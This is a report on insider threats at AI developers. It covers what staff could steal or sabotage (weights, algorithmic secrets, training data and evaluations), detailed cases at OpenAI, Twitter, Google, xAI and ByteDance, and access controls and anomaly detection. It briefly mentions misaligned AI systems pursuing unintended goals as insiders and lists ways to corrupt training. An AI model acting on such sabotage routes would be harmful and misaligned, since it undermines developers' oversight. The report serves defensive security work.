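# Insider threats in AI companies: detecting compromised staff and the cost of reporting a colleague

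## What an insider threat is and what an AI company has to protect

An insider threat is the risk that someone with legitimate access to an organisation will harm it. The person may want money, serve a foreign state, hold a grievance or act under pressure from someone else. Intelligence agencies and defence contractors have worked on the problem for decades. AI companies are newer to it because their models and methods have only recently become valuable enough for a government to want to steal.

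### Careless, malicious and compromised insiders

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defines an insider broadly in its general guidance, *Defining Insider Threats*, as anyone who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them. This includes contractors, vendors, a repair worker with a badge, and a person who knows the company's strategy but has no special computer account. This report uses the term more narrowly, for people whose jobs give them authorised access to an organisation's premises, systems or information. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) also treats misaligned AI systems as insiders, meaning systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend, but this report covers only people.

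Careless insiders mean no harm. They hold a secure door open for a stranger, ignore a security update or send a document to the wrong address. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had such a lapse when it accidentally exposed nearly 2,000 source code files for about three hours, according to Value The Markets' *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI*.

Malicious insiders act for their own benefit or out of resentment. CISA describes people who want to "get even" after a missed promotion or bonus, and others who take intellectual property hoping to advance their careers. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a 2026 study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues for the American research organisation RAND, cites an AI example. In a 2025 US indictment, prosecutors alleged that an employee of a large technology firm uploaded proprietary technical information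 and left to start a company.

A compromised employee serves an outside party's interests against the employer's. The outsider may pay, persuade or seduce an employee, or may train a candidate and help them get the job. Extortion often starts with a small favour that the outsider presents as harmless. The outsider then tells the employee that the favour was a serious offence and threatens to expose them if they refuse to continue. The closest example at an AI company remains unproved. US prosecutors have charged an OpenAI engineer with planting a listening device in a conference room, and they allege that the engineer was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026).

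These kinds of people differ in motive, which an employer cannot observe directly. When an engineer copies training code to a personal laptop, the computer log looks the same whether they want to work at the weekend, are planning a start-up, or have a handler abroad.

### What an insider could take or damage

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with a copy can run the model, so a thief gets a working product immediately, without doing any further research. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) adds that the thief could remove the safety training and use the model without any of the developer's safeguards. Weights are too large to memorise. A model with a trillion of them, at two bytes each, fills two terabytes, so stealing them requires either a very large file transfer or the physical removal of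 storage devices. A developer can also keep weights on a few guarded servers and off laptops, which makes them easier to protect than most of the company's knowledge.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, and no confirmed case appears to have become public in the year since. OpenAI said in October 2026 that it had no indication that an engineer it had just fired had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data. The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that the defences are good, because a company can fail to notice a theft or keep quiet about one, and the safety report cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

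Algorithmic secrets are unpublished knowledge of how to build or train better models, such as a new architecture, a way of cleaning data, a method for the last stage of training, or a trick that makes a finished model cheaper to run. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who call them algorithmic insights, give a rough idea of what they are worth. For language models from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer whose methods were a year out of date would need about 2.8 times (2^(12/8)) as much computing power for the same result. Published research accounts for part of that progress, so the figure overstates what any one company's secrets are worth, but it explains why a competitor or a government would want them.

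Many of these secrets are small enough to remember. Participants in a 2025 RAND workshop thought that an idea as compact as the attention mechanism, the core of modern language models' design, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Other secrets are too big to remember, such as a custom training pipeline with tens of thousands of lines of code. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong link between how valuable a secret is and how hard it is to carry away.

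The value of a stolen method depends on who receives it. Someone without chips, data and engineers may get little use from it but could still sell it to a better-equipped buyer. A capable developer can use it repeatedly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A developer who had obtained it before publication would not have had a new model to run immediately, but could have improved every model trained afterwards.

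Source code usually leaves a company as a file, which can be small. The code Anthropic exposed had more than 500,000 lines. At an assumed 40 characters a line, that is about 20 megabytes, a hundred-thousandth the size of the two-terabyte model above, and a transfer that small is hard to notice in an ordinary day's traffic. An engineer who has worked on the code for months may also remember the few passages that matter.

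An insider can damage a training run without taking anything. Delaney and colleagues list several ways to do it: poisoning the artificial data on which a model trains, tampering with the tasks or evaluations that shape it, or corrupting the training code or the AI systems that grade its output. The insider needs permission to change these things, but doesn't need to download large files or memorize anything. The effects may be hard to detect, and they can compound because companies increasingly use one model to help build the next.

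An insider could also misuse a company's internal models. Staff often use a developer's strongest models for weeks or months before release, sometimes in versions without the usual safety filters. Anthropic made Mythos Preview available inside the company at least six weeks before announcing it in April 2026. Delaney and colleagues warn that an employee could use such a model for a large cyberattack or for work on biological weapons.

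Customer data covers what people type into a chatbot and what businesses upload to it. An insider needs a bulk export to take the records of many customers, but one well-known person's conversation or one client's takeover plan is short enough to remember or photograph from a screen.

Executives' plans are the easiest information to steal, because a person can learn them by sitting in a meeting or listening through a hidden microphone. ABC News reports that the conference room in the OpenAI case hosted leadership meetings and briefings with government officials. States have gone to considerable trouble to overhear such conversations. In 2004, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, Australian agents posed as aid workers renovating government offices in East Timor to plant listening devices in the cabinet room during negotiations over oil. An employee would not need a disguise because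 they already have access to the building.

### What makes AI teams unusual

Drug companies and chip makers guard valuable secrets too. AI companies differ mainly in how many of the usual weaknesses they have at once.

Full knowledge of a method is sometimes concentrated in a small research team, so a single member can give all of it away. Keeping the group small is still sensible, because each extra person could also leak the method. But a company can't always do this, because engineers and IT staff have to learn many techniques before anyone can use them.

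The openness of AI research also helps spies. Researchers give talks, present posters and have dinner with people from other laboratories. Intelligence officers use a technique called elicitation, in which they steer a friendly technical conversation towards what they want to know and let the other person volunteer it. A researcher may see nothing wrong in answering, particularly if the company has never made clear which details can be published. The RAND workshop participants, about twenty specialists, consistently put threats that work through people at the top of their concerns. This was their judgement rather than a count of actual leaks, and leaks through conversation would be hard to count.

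Rival companies hire from each other, and employees who move remember what they learned in their old jobs. An offer of a better job may be enough to obtain that knowledge, and most such offers are ordinary. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that former employees may not even recognise that something they know is proprietary. The specialists they consulted rated this route as feasible for the weakest class of attacker in the study, roughly one person with limited security skills, several days and a budget of up to $1,000.

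AI companies employ people from many countries, which gives foreign governments ways to pressure them whatever their loyalties. A government can extort an employee by threatening family members, which is easier when the family lives within its borders. The engineer in the OpenAI case is a Saudi national who previously worked at Meta, according to *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’* (Combs, 2026), but one case doesn't show how common either part of that background is. Nationality is also a poor predictor of who will become a spy. Robert Hanssen, a senior FBI official motivated by money, and Ana Montes, a US defence intelligence analyst whose recruiters appealed to her political views, were both Americans who spied on their own government.

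The newest weakness comes from the companies' own products. To read a restricted document, an employee once had to know where it was and have permission to open it. Now an internal AI assistant with broad access to code and files can answer a simple question using material the employee is not allowed to see, whether the employee is compromised or merely curious. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that security staff at leading AI companies see this as a growing concern.

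### Noticing an insider, and two kinds of report

A company can learn about a compromised employee from activity records, behavioural warning signs and colleagues. Activity records show who opened, copied or sent what. A behavioural warning sign is an observable act or change in a person that is thought to make insider harm more likely, such as an open threat to get revenge on a manager. Colleagues may notice such activity or warning signs themselves, and they also hear what people say in casual conversation.

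These sources work better for some assets than for others. Two terabytes of weights leaving a server should show up in a log, but a memorised training method or a plan overheard in a meeting leaves no trace there beyond the ordinary work through which the person learned it. A company therefore has to rely more on what people see and hear for the assets that are easiest to carry. CISA's *Insider Threat Mitigation* puts staff awareness alongside physical security and the protection of information. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the agency's longer guide, revised in September 2026, is meant to teach employees which behaviour may signal a risk.

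Whether an employer wants to hear a report can depend on whom it accuses. A peer report tells the employer about a colleague's conduct. If an engineer tells the security team that a teammate photographed a screen full of training code, the employer has every reason to want to know. Whistleblowing is the disclosure, to someone inside the organisation or to outsiders, of wrongdoing or danger for which the organisation itself is responsible. Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, did this in 2013 when he gave journalists classified documents about the agency's mass collection of telephone records. Because the disclosure accused the agency itself, the agency had its own reasons to stop it.

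Whistleblowers and insider threats can be hard to tell apart in practice. Pistillo and colleagues include Snowden in their list of past insider cases, and from the agency's point of view he was a man with authorised access who took secrets out. A security team that watches for unusual downloads will flag a person gathering evidence of a safety problem just as it flags a thief. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list whistleblower protection among the basic measures against insider threats, along with security training and exit procedures. One plausible reason is that employees who trust an internal channel for raising concerns have less cause to take documents out of the company.

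## Known and alleged cases of compromised staff

Five public cases show how companies have found out about insiders. Four are from AI developers (OpenAI, Google, xAI and ByteDance), and the fifth is from Twitter, where Saudi officials recruited staff in 2014 and 2015. Juries have convicted one defendant in the Google case and one in the Twitter case. The other three cases rest largely on accusations by prosecutors or employers. The Twitter case is the only one in which a jury has found that an employee worked as a foreign government's agent.

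### The recording device at OpenAI

Abdulrahman Alfozan, 35, an engineer who joined OpenAI in July 2025, is accused of bugging a conference room. FBI agents arrested him on 9 October 2026, and OpenAI fired him. Federal prosecutors in San Francisco have charged him with intercepting conversations. Kanchwala reports in *Who Is Abdulrahman Alfozan?* that prosecutors say he had no authority to enter the room. He is presumed innocent, and no jury has yet heard the evidence.

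The investigation seems to have started with the device, before anyone suspected a particular person. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), a blog post summarising CNBC's court reporting, states that the device was found on 30 September but doesn't identify who found it. On 5 October a camera filmed Alfozan in the room. ABC News reports that the footage shows him allegedly checking the device, while KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* describes him as planting it. ABC's description fits the other allegations better, because prosecutors say he already had recordings from throughout September. OpenAI probably found the device, set up a hidden camera and waited to see who came back. The company said it identified Alfozan itself and then referred the matter to the FBI.

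Prosecutors say they found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's personal computer. Dozens were recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI, and many of these included discussions of what prosecutors say "may be trade secrets". At least one meeting involved representatives of a foreign government, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026). The article also reports an allegation that he had AI-generated transcripts of some recordings and had sorted them by date and content. If that is true, he meant to use the material, but it doesn't show whether he meant to keep it for himself or give it to someone else.

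The evidence for the alleged foreign connection comes mostly from messages on Alfozan's phone. In a memo asking the court to keep him in jail, prosecutors wrote that he was in contact with the Saudi royal over WhatsApp throughout 2025 and 2026. He started at OpenAI about halfway through 2025, so the contact may have begun before he had access to the company's secrets. The royal allegedly told him that Saudi Arabia was launching an AI initiative and asked him to join. In May 2026 the royal wrote that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did, and Alfozan answered "100", which prosecutors read as agreement. Focal News reports that he also exchanged messages with representatives of the Saudi communications ministry.

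According to prosecutors, the royal repeatedly asked Alfozan when he would leave OpenAI, and Alfozan replied that he would stay until his stock vested. Technology companies usually pay engineers partly in shares, which the engineers receive only after staying for a set time. An engineer with an innocent job offer might give the same answer. The messages ABC News quotes are about hiring him and contain no request for a recording, a document or other information from inside OpenAI. This is the main gap in the theory that he was working for the Saudi state.

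His travel plans also raised suspicion. Investigators found a note titled "Riyadh tasks", last edited on 13 September, which listed finding an apartment, a job for his wife and a Saudi passport for his son. He had a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for the day his parental leave was due to start, 12 October. After the arrest, his wife and infant son left without him. Prosecutors allege that a Saudi military official bought their tickets, which were in business class according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles then offered to pay his bail, whatever the amount. A government might do this to help a citizen in trouble abroad or to keep someone silent, and the offer alone doesn't show which.

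OpenAI could have seen very little of this beforehand. The company knew about the parental leave, and a colleague would have seen a new father preparing to take it. OpenAI could perhaps have learned that Alfozan was a venture partner at a Saudi investment firm, which lists a member of the royal family as another partner. CNBC did not report any accusation against that partner, and prosecutors have not publicly named the person who sent the messages. Someone near the conference room might have noticed Alfozan going in. The WhatsApp messages, the note and the audio files were on private devices, and prosecutors say he researched recording equipment through his wife's account with an AI chatbot. Employers ordinarily cannot see any of that.

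### What Alfozan is alleged to have taken

In its October statement, OpenAI reported no sign of improper access to weights, source code or customer data. On 24 November, Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* that prosecutors had described a wider taking of information, saying Alfozan had uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential files.

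Both statements can be true. OpenAI's statement covered only three kinds of material, and strategy documents and meeting notes are not among them. The company also limited it to what it knew "at this time", a few days after the arrest, when the FBI was still examining his devices. The alleged photographs would have been especially hard for OpenAI to rule out, because a log may show that an employee opened a document but not that they then photographed the screen. An upload from a company computer is easier to spot, but the employer wouldn't see one from a personal computer.

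In a mid-November motion for release, Alfozan's lawyer, David Rizk, wrote that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that Rizk had assumed, without support, that their investigation was over. They had earlier told the court that Alfozan could face further serious charges, but they had filed none by the time the court ruled on his release.

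The charge is much narrower than the public discussion of the case. Craig Missakian, the US attorney in San Francisco, linked the arrest to efforts to prosecute people who steal American technology, and the director of national intelligence called the case a serious situation that showed why the race for superintelligence matters to national security. But Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026) points out that the complaint does not allege spying. To convict him of intercepting conversations, prosecutors need to prove that he deliberately recorded people without permission, but not that anyone asked him to.

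Magistrate Judge Alex Tse eventually took a similar view. On 19 October he refused bail because he saw a significant risk that Alfozan would flee, and he compared the consulate's offer to a "blank check". On 24 November he allowed release on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," he said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. Alfozan had to put up half the money himself, and three longtime friends guaranteed the rest. He also had to wear an ankle monitor and stay in Northern California.

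The next day, prosecutors asked the court to revoke the release, arguing that his Saudi ties gave him as much reason to flee as before. The court scheduled a hearing for 3 December. His lawyer says he has followed every condition. Jury selection is due to begin on 20 January 2027.

It is therefore too early to call Alfozan a compromised employee. He was one if the charge is true and he was collecting material for a Saudi project, but if he recorded executives to help his own career or investments, he was a malicious insider acting for himself. A conviction on the present charge would not establish whom he was acting for.

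### Recruitment at Twitter

In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2019), an FBI agent accused two Twitter employees, Ahmad Abouammo and Ali Alzabarah, and an intermediary, Ahmed Almutairi, of acting for Saudi Arabia in the United States without notifying the attorney general. US law requires this notice from anyone who acts in the country under a foreign government's direction, with exceptions for diplomats and some others. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo et al.*, a Saudi official who represented the royal family gave the employees user names that interested the Saudi government, including some that belonged to dissidents and critics.

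Abouammo managed Twitter's partnerships with media organisations and public figures in the Middle East. His job gave him a good reason to talk to Saudi officials, so the contact looked normal. One official gave him a luxury watch at a meeting in London in late 2014, and at least $200,000 followed, some of it through a relative's bank account in Lebanon. In return he looked up private details, such as the email address and phone number behind an anonymous account that criticised the royal family. Colleagues could not see the bank transfers, and although the watch was easier to notice, people in his line of work receive gifts from clients.

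Alzabarah was an engineer who kept the site running, and his job did not require him to read users' personal information. Prosecutors allege that he began reading it within days of meeting the Saudi official in Washington in May 2015, and opened the data of more than 6,000 accounts over the next six months. His notes allegedly showed that he hoped for a secure position in Saudi Arabia for himself and his family.

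An outside warning seems to have prompted Twitter to examine its own records, which already contained the evidence. *The New York Times* reported in 2018 that Western intelligence officials had warned Twitter's executives about Alzabarah in late 2015. When managers confronted him that December, he said he had looked at the accounts out of curiosity. They put him on leave and escorted him from the building. He flew to Saudi Arabia the next day, before anyone could arrest him. He and Almutairi have never faced trial, and the claims about them remain allegations.

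FBI agents questioned Abouammo at his home in Seattle in 2018. He gave them a false invoice to make one of the payments look like a consulting fee, which led to a separate charge of falsifying a document. A jury in San Francisco convicted him in August 2022 of acting as a Saudi agent and of several related crimes, and a judge sentenced him to three and a half years in prison. An appeals court upheld the convictions in December 2024 but ordered a new sentencing.

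The Supreme Court then ruled on 11 June 2026 that prosecutors must bring the false-document charge in Washington state, where Abouammo sent the invoice, according to Law360's *Ahmad Abouammo, Petitioner v. United States*. The fact that the investigators were based in California was not enough to hold the trial there. The ruling covered only where prosecutors could try that charge, not whether he had worked for Saudi Arabia.

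### Departing engineers at Google and xAI

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than a thousand confidential files to a personal cloud account over about a year from May 2022. The files described Google's custom AI chips and the systems that make thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. The secrets in the indictment did not include model weights, but the files would have helped a competitor build the machines that train AI models.

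In June 2022 the head of a Chinese start-up offered Ding the post of chief technology officer at roughly $14,800 a month. The uploads had already begun by then, so the offer can't have prompted them. By May 2023 Ding had founded his own company in China, and he told potential investors that it could reproduce Google's computing platform. He spent months in China raising money while Google still employed him.

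In December 2023 Google noticed that Ding had uploaded more files while he was in China. Ding told an investigator that he wanted them as proof of the work he had done, and he signed a statement that he had deleted them. He then booked a one-way ticket to Beijing and resigned. A few days later Google learned that he had presented himself at an investors' conference in Beijing as the chief executive of another company. Google searched his older network activity only after learning this, and found a year of uploads that had begun nineteen months earlier.

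Google also checked its security footage, which showed another employee scanning Ding's badge at an American office while Ding was in China, so that Ding appeared to be at work. The employee knew Ding was away, but may have thought of this as a small favour to a travelling colleague.

A San Francisco jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Each espionage count carries up to 15 years in prison and each theft count up to 10. Economic espionage means stealing a trade secret while intending or knowing that it will benefit a foreign government. Prosecutors relied partly on Ding's own statements that he wanted to help China build world-class computing capacity. They did not have to prove that Chinese officials had recruited him, and his desire to run a company explains much of what he did. At trial, his lawyers argued that Google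 had let thousands of employees see the documents and so had not treated them as secrets. The jury rejected this defence, but such broad access does make detection harder, because an employee who opens a file that thousands are allowed to open does not stand out.

The accusations against Xuechen Li, an early engineer at xAI, do not involve a foreign state. In a civil complaint in August 2025, xAI, which develops the Grok models, alleged that Li sold about $7 million of company stock, accepted a job at OpenAI and copied confidential files to a personal system on 25 July. He resigned three days later. The company said that it discovered the copying in August through a review of its security logs, and that Li then admitted taking some files. It also accused him of deleting records to hide what he had done.

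In September 2025, a federal judge temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI. Such an order preserves the situation while a case continues and does not decide who is right. In a separate lawsuit, xAI accused OpenAI of hiring xAI staff to get xAI's secrets. The judge dismissed the first version of that suit in February 2026 because xAI had not described any misconduct by OpenAI itself. An employee may take files without the new employer asking for them, perhaps to impress that employer or to keep a copy of their own work.

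The stock sale was the clearest sign that xAI could have seen in advance. Alfozan allegedly delayed leaving OpenAI for a similar financial reason. A company that pays its engineers in shares knows when they can afford to leave, and it could review downloads more closely around those dates. But most of the people it checked would not be taking company data.

### Alleged sabotage at ByteDance

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern in August 2024 and said in October that he had maliciously interfered with the training of a research team's model. According to online rumours, he had disrupted more than 8,000 chips and cost the company tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called these figures greatly exaggerated and said that its commercial products were unaffected.

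Chinese media reports suggested that the intern acted out of a grievance over his share of the company's computing resources. No outsider is known to have approached him. If the reports are right, he needed no more access than the ordinary permission to change code on machines that other researchers also used.

The sabotage showed up as training runs that kept failing. Such failures are common in AI research and mostly come from programming mistakes or faulty hardware, so a team has little reason to suspect sabotage first. An anonymous open letter, written by people who said they were affected colleagues, claimed that the team searched for the cause for weeks while the intern attended the meetings about it. This would mean the team was sharing its progress with the person causing the failures, but nobody has independently confirmed the claim.

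In November 2024 ByteDance sued the intern in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology. The next month he and his co-authors won a best paper award at NeurIPS, one of the leading AI conferences, for research he had done partly at ByteDance. Employers can judge someone's ability from a strong research record, but not their trustworthiness.

### How the cases compare

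The table treats the two Twitter employees separately because investigators reached them in different ways.

| Person and company | Motive | Visible beforehand | Means of discovery | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI | Unproved; prosecutors point to Saudi efforts to hire him | Planned leave, role at a Saudi investment firm, alleged entry to a restricted room | Discovery of the device, then camera footage | Awaiting trial for intercepting conversations |
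| Ahmad Abouammo, Twitter | Money | Contact with Saudi officials, which his job required | FBI investigation | Convicted in 2022; Supreme Court ruling on the false-document charge in 2026 |
| Ali Alzabarah, Twitter | Allegedly a secure future in Saudi Arabia | Thousands of account searches with no work purpose | Reported warning from Western intelligence officials | Charged; fled in 2015 |
| Linwei Ding, Google | His own company in China | Long absences, a public role at another company | Upload alert, conference appearance, then a search of old logs | Convicted in January 2026 |
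| Xuechen Li, xAI | Unproved; he had accepted a job at a competitor | Large stock sale, resignation | Review of security logs | Civil suit; temporary order in September 2025 |
| Intern, ByteDance | Reportedly a grievance over computing resources | Repeated training failures | Internal investigation | Dismissed; civil suit from November 2024 |

Activity records contributed to detection in most of these cases, but often late. Google and Twitter both had records of the misconduct for months before anyone examined them closely. Each company looked at one person's history because of information from outside its logs, a conference appearance in Google's case and an intelligence warning in Twitter's. A company can therefore collect the right data and still miss an insider if nobody has a reason to examine it.

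None of the five investigations is publicly known to have started with a colleague's report about a suspicious person. ByteDance comes closest, because the researchers whose work kept failing probably helped to trace the cause, but they were reporting a technical problem. An OpenAI employee may have found the device, and a Google employee may have passed on the news from Beijing, but neither company has described a report from an employee. OpenAI staff had complained in earlier years about the company's security in general, not about Alfozan.

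Colleagues' reports may still be useful, because a successful report may never become public. If an engineer tells a manager that a teammate is copying unusual amounts of code, the manager might talk to the teammate, remove their access, and perhaps arrange a quiet departure, without criminal charges or press coverage. Court papers also focus on evidence that can convince a jury, such as files and messages, and may leave out the conversation that first made someone curious. Cold War spy cases are more informative here because investigators later asked colleagues what they had noticed.

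The same problem affects every other column of the table, because the table contains only people who were caught or accused. Suppose 100 insiders copy files and another 100 memorize secrets and take them that way. If companies catch half of the first group and 2% of the second, the public will hear about 50 people who copied files and two who memorized secrets. Copying files will appear to account for 96% of the problem when it accounts for half. The known cases can't correct this error because they leave out the people companies failed to find.

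The cases also can't show how well any warning sign works. Alfozan and Ding both held one-way tickets, but so do many honest engineers who move home or take long leave. A company would need to know how many innocent employees also had the sign to judge it, and trial records don't include that number.

Selection also affects which nationalities appear in the table. US prosecutors and intelligence agencies put particular effort into finding Saudi and Chinese espionage, so those cases are more likely to surface. Abouammo, the only one of the six convicted of acting as a foreign agent, is an American citizen.

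## Limiting access and monitoring activity

Some protections apply to all staff all the time. Unlike the searches of old logs at Google and Twitter, they don't depend on someone first suspecting a particular person. Most limit what each employee can access. Anomaly detection monitors how employees use their access, with software that learns normal activity and flags departures from it.

### Controls that need no suspicion

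A background check can stop a planted candidate, or someone with a history of fraud, from getting access. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI companies give every job one of five sensitivity levels, depending on how close it brings a person to the most capable models and the systems that protect them. All staff would fill in a disclosure form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. For the top two levels, the company would also interview the candidate and their references.

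An outsider can recruit an employee years after they join, so the company would repeat the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. From the middle level up, staff would also have to report foreign contacts. This rule would have required Alfozan to disclose his alleged messages with a Saudi royal, and hiding them would have been a violation.

Governments can find out much more about a candidate than companies can. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the US government judges all cleared staff against common guidelines, keeps vetting them while they work, and monitors activity on classified networks. It also has intelligence files. A private employer has only lawfully available records and whatever the candidate discloses, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether that can ever be enough against the most capable states. The checks also delay a new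 researcher's start, unless the company grants provisional access with extra safeguards, and some candidates will take another job rather than wait.

Least privilege, the rule that each person gets only the access their current task needs, limits what any one employee can take and shortens the list of suspects after a leak. In its first study of weight security, published in 2024, RAND urged companies to take several steps right away, including reducing the number of people authorised to access weights. But under least privilege, researchers have to ask for access to another team's code and wait for it, even when they only want to find a bug or borrow an idea. For years, OpenAI chose convenience and kept most of its code in one shared repository.

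AI assistants make access limits harder to apply. According to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a court filing alleges that Alfozan used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to learn who was likely to meet Saudi ministers. If he had no permission to see the documents himself, an assistant restricted to files its user could read would not have given him this information. In *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026), researchers conclude that companies need tighter controls on employee access. But file permissions would not prevent someone from using a recorder in a meeting room.

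Separating projects, or compartmentalisation, divides knowledge so that few people hold all of it. A team that cleans training data, for example, does not need to know the new model's architecture. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat this as the central principle for protecting algorithmic secrets, because server security can't protect ideas that staff remember. It also probably hinders research more than any other control. Two teams may solve the same problem without knowing it, and a mistake can go unnoticed for longer if finding it requires seeing both teams' work.

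Requiring two people to approve an action stops an employee from copying weights or changing a guarded system alone. Software can enforce this rule by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither half works without the other. The rule doesn't stop two people who collude, although rotating the pairs makes collusion harder. It also fails if the second person approves without looking, perhaps as a favour like the badge scan at Google. The cost is greatest when something breaks. If 10,000 chips at an assumed $2 an hour each sit idle for an hour while an engineer looks for someone to approve a repair, the company loses $20,000.

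Thiergart and colleagues would go further for model weights and keep them in sealed-off parts of the network called enclaves. Code could run there only after being tested and signed, and nobody could type commands and see the results immediately, as many researchers normally do when exploring a model. The enclave's outgoing connection would also have a physical speed limit. At an assumed limit of one megabyte per second, copying out a two-terabyte model would take 23 days, which gives the company time to notice. The same limit might make it impossible to train one model across several sites. Researchers could still run quick, unreviewed experiments in confined environments elsewhere on the internal network.

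Security staff can sweep rooms for hidden microphones and cameras. *How OpenAI Used AI to Detect Insider Threats* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI's security staff found the device in its conference room during a routine sweep. Sweeps hardly slow research, because staff can do them when the room is empty. But a recorder keeps working until the next sweep, as the alleged month of recordings at OpenAI suggests.

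Security also takes engineers away from other work. In August 2026, an OpenAI executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to improving its security infrastructure, according to one person familiar with the matter cited by AsiaOne. Will DePue, a researcher who had left OpenAI that April, wrote that leaders in such a tight race "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

### How anomaly detection works

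The software starts with records that most companies already keep: when people log on, which files they open or copy, which websites they visit, whom they email, and when they plug in a storage device. It also needs a staff directory that lists each person's role and team. It then groups the records by person and by period, which can be a day or a session from logging on to logging off.

Next, the monitoring system turns each period of activity into a row of numbers. In *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation*, Kausar, Muallem and colleagues (2026) used counts and indicators for activity outside working hours, copied files, sensitive files, suspicious web use, and emails and attachments sent outside the company. They also measured how far each person's behaviour differed from that of people in the same role.

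The software learns what is normal from records of past activity. Suppose an engineer copies 40 files on an average day, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 10. On Tuesday she copies 90, which is (90 − 40)/10 = 5 standard deviations above her own average and extremely unusual for her. If her teammates copied 85 files on average that day, with a standard deviation of 15, she is only (90 − 85)/15 = 0.33 standard deviations above their average. The team is probably moving its files to a new server, but a system that used only her own history would have raised an alarm.

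Real systems combine dozens of such measurements, often with a neural network called an autoencoder. The network compresses each row into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the original from them. It learns mostly from ordinary days, so it rebuilds those more accurately than unusual ones. *Signal Decomposition Reveals Structure in Insider Threat Detection under Sparse Temporal Data* (2026) describes one such method, which splits the rebuilding error into parts and combines them into one score for each period.

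A high score means only that the activity was unusual. Analysts start with the highest scores and work down until they run out of time. Researchers call the number of alerts analysts can handle the investigation budget. The stopping point matters a great deal because almost everyone is innocent, so even a low error rate produces many false alarms.

For each alert, an analyst looks for an ordinary explanation, such as a new assignment, a deadline or a request from a manager. If none turns up, the analyst can look at other records, ask the manager, talk to the employee or suspend their access. Some systems automate part of this by raising an alert only when they find several kinds of evidence, for example a large download and an email to a personal address. This makes alerts more reliable but slower, and a theft may be over before the second piece of evidence appears.

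### What the evaluations found

Companies rarely share their employees' logs, so researchers usually test detectors on synthetic data, most often a family of datasets from CERT, a security group at Carnegie Mellon University. According to *Insight-LLM* (2025), one version covers 1,000 simulated employees from January 2010 to June 2011. Experts planted 7,316 of its 32.8 million activities, or about one in 4,500, as the work of 70 insiders.

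Kausar and colleagues tested their system on 252 people from this dataset, with 76,622 days of individual activity, 966 of them malicious. Requiring several kinds of evidence cut false alarms from about 80 a day to about 6. The system caught 81% of the insiders, and 58% of the people it flagged were insiders. If the sample included all 70 of the dataset's insiders, the system would have caught 57, missed 13, and flagged 42 of the 182 innocent employees. Insiders would also have made up more than a quarter of the sample. Their share at a real company is far smaller, so a much smaller proportion of flags would be correct.

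High scores on CERT data also don't carry over well to other data. *Chimera* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used AI agents to simulate the staff of a technology company, a finance firm and a medical institution, with some of the agents attacking their employer. It compared four detection methods using the F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of attacks caught, and is 1 for a perfect detector. All four methods scored between 0.91 and 0.96 on CERT data, but between 0.70 and 0.82 when trained and tested on the simulated technology company.

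When Yu and colleagues trained the detectors on CERT data and tested them on the simulated organisations, three of the four flagged everything, including innocent activity. Five security experts rated how realistic samples of the logs looked, giving CERT an average of 1.78 out of 5 and the new data 4.20. The new data is also artificial, and attacks made up 30% of the items in these tests, so the results can't show how well the detectors would work in a real company. They do show that a high score on CERT is weak evidence that a detector will work in another workplace.

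CERT also lacks workplace chat, task tickets and proposed code changes, where much of an AI company's work now happens. *OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) includes all of these and tested ten language models acting as analysts. Models with equally accurate final verdicts differed about a hundredfold in how often they raised false alarms on normal activity. The accuracy scores are rough because the test had only three insiders, but a buyer who compared accuracy alone could choose a model that produces more alerts than analysts can handle.

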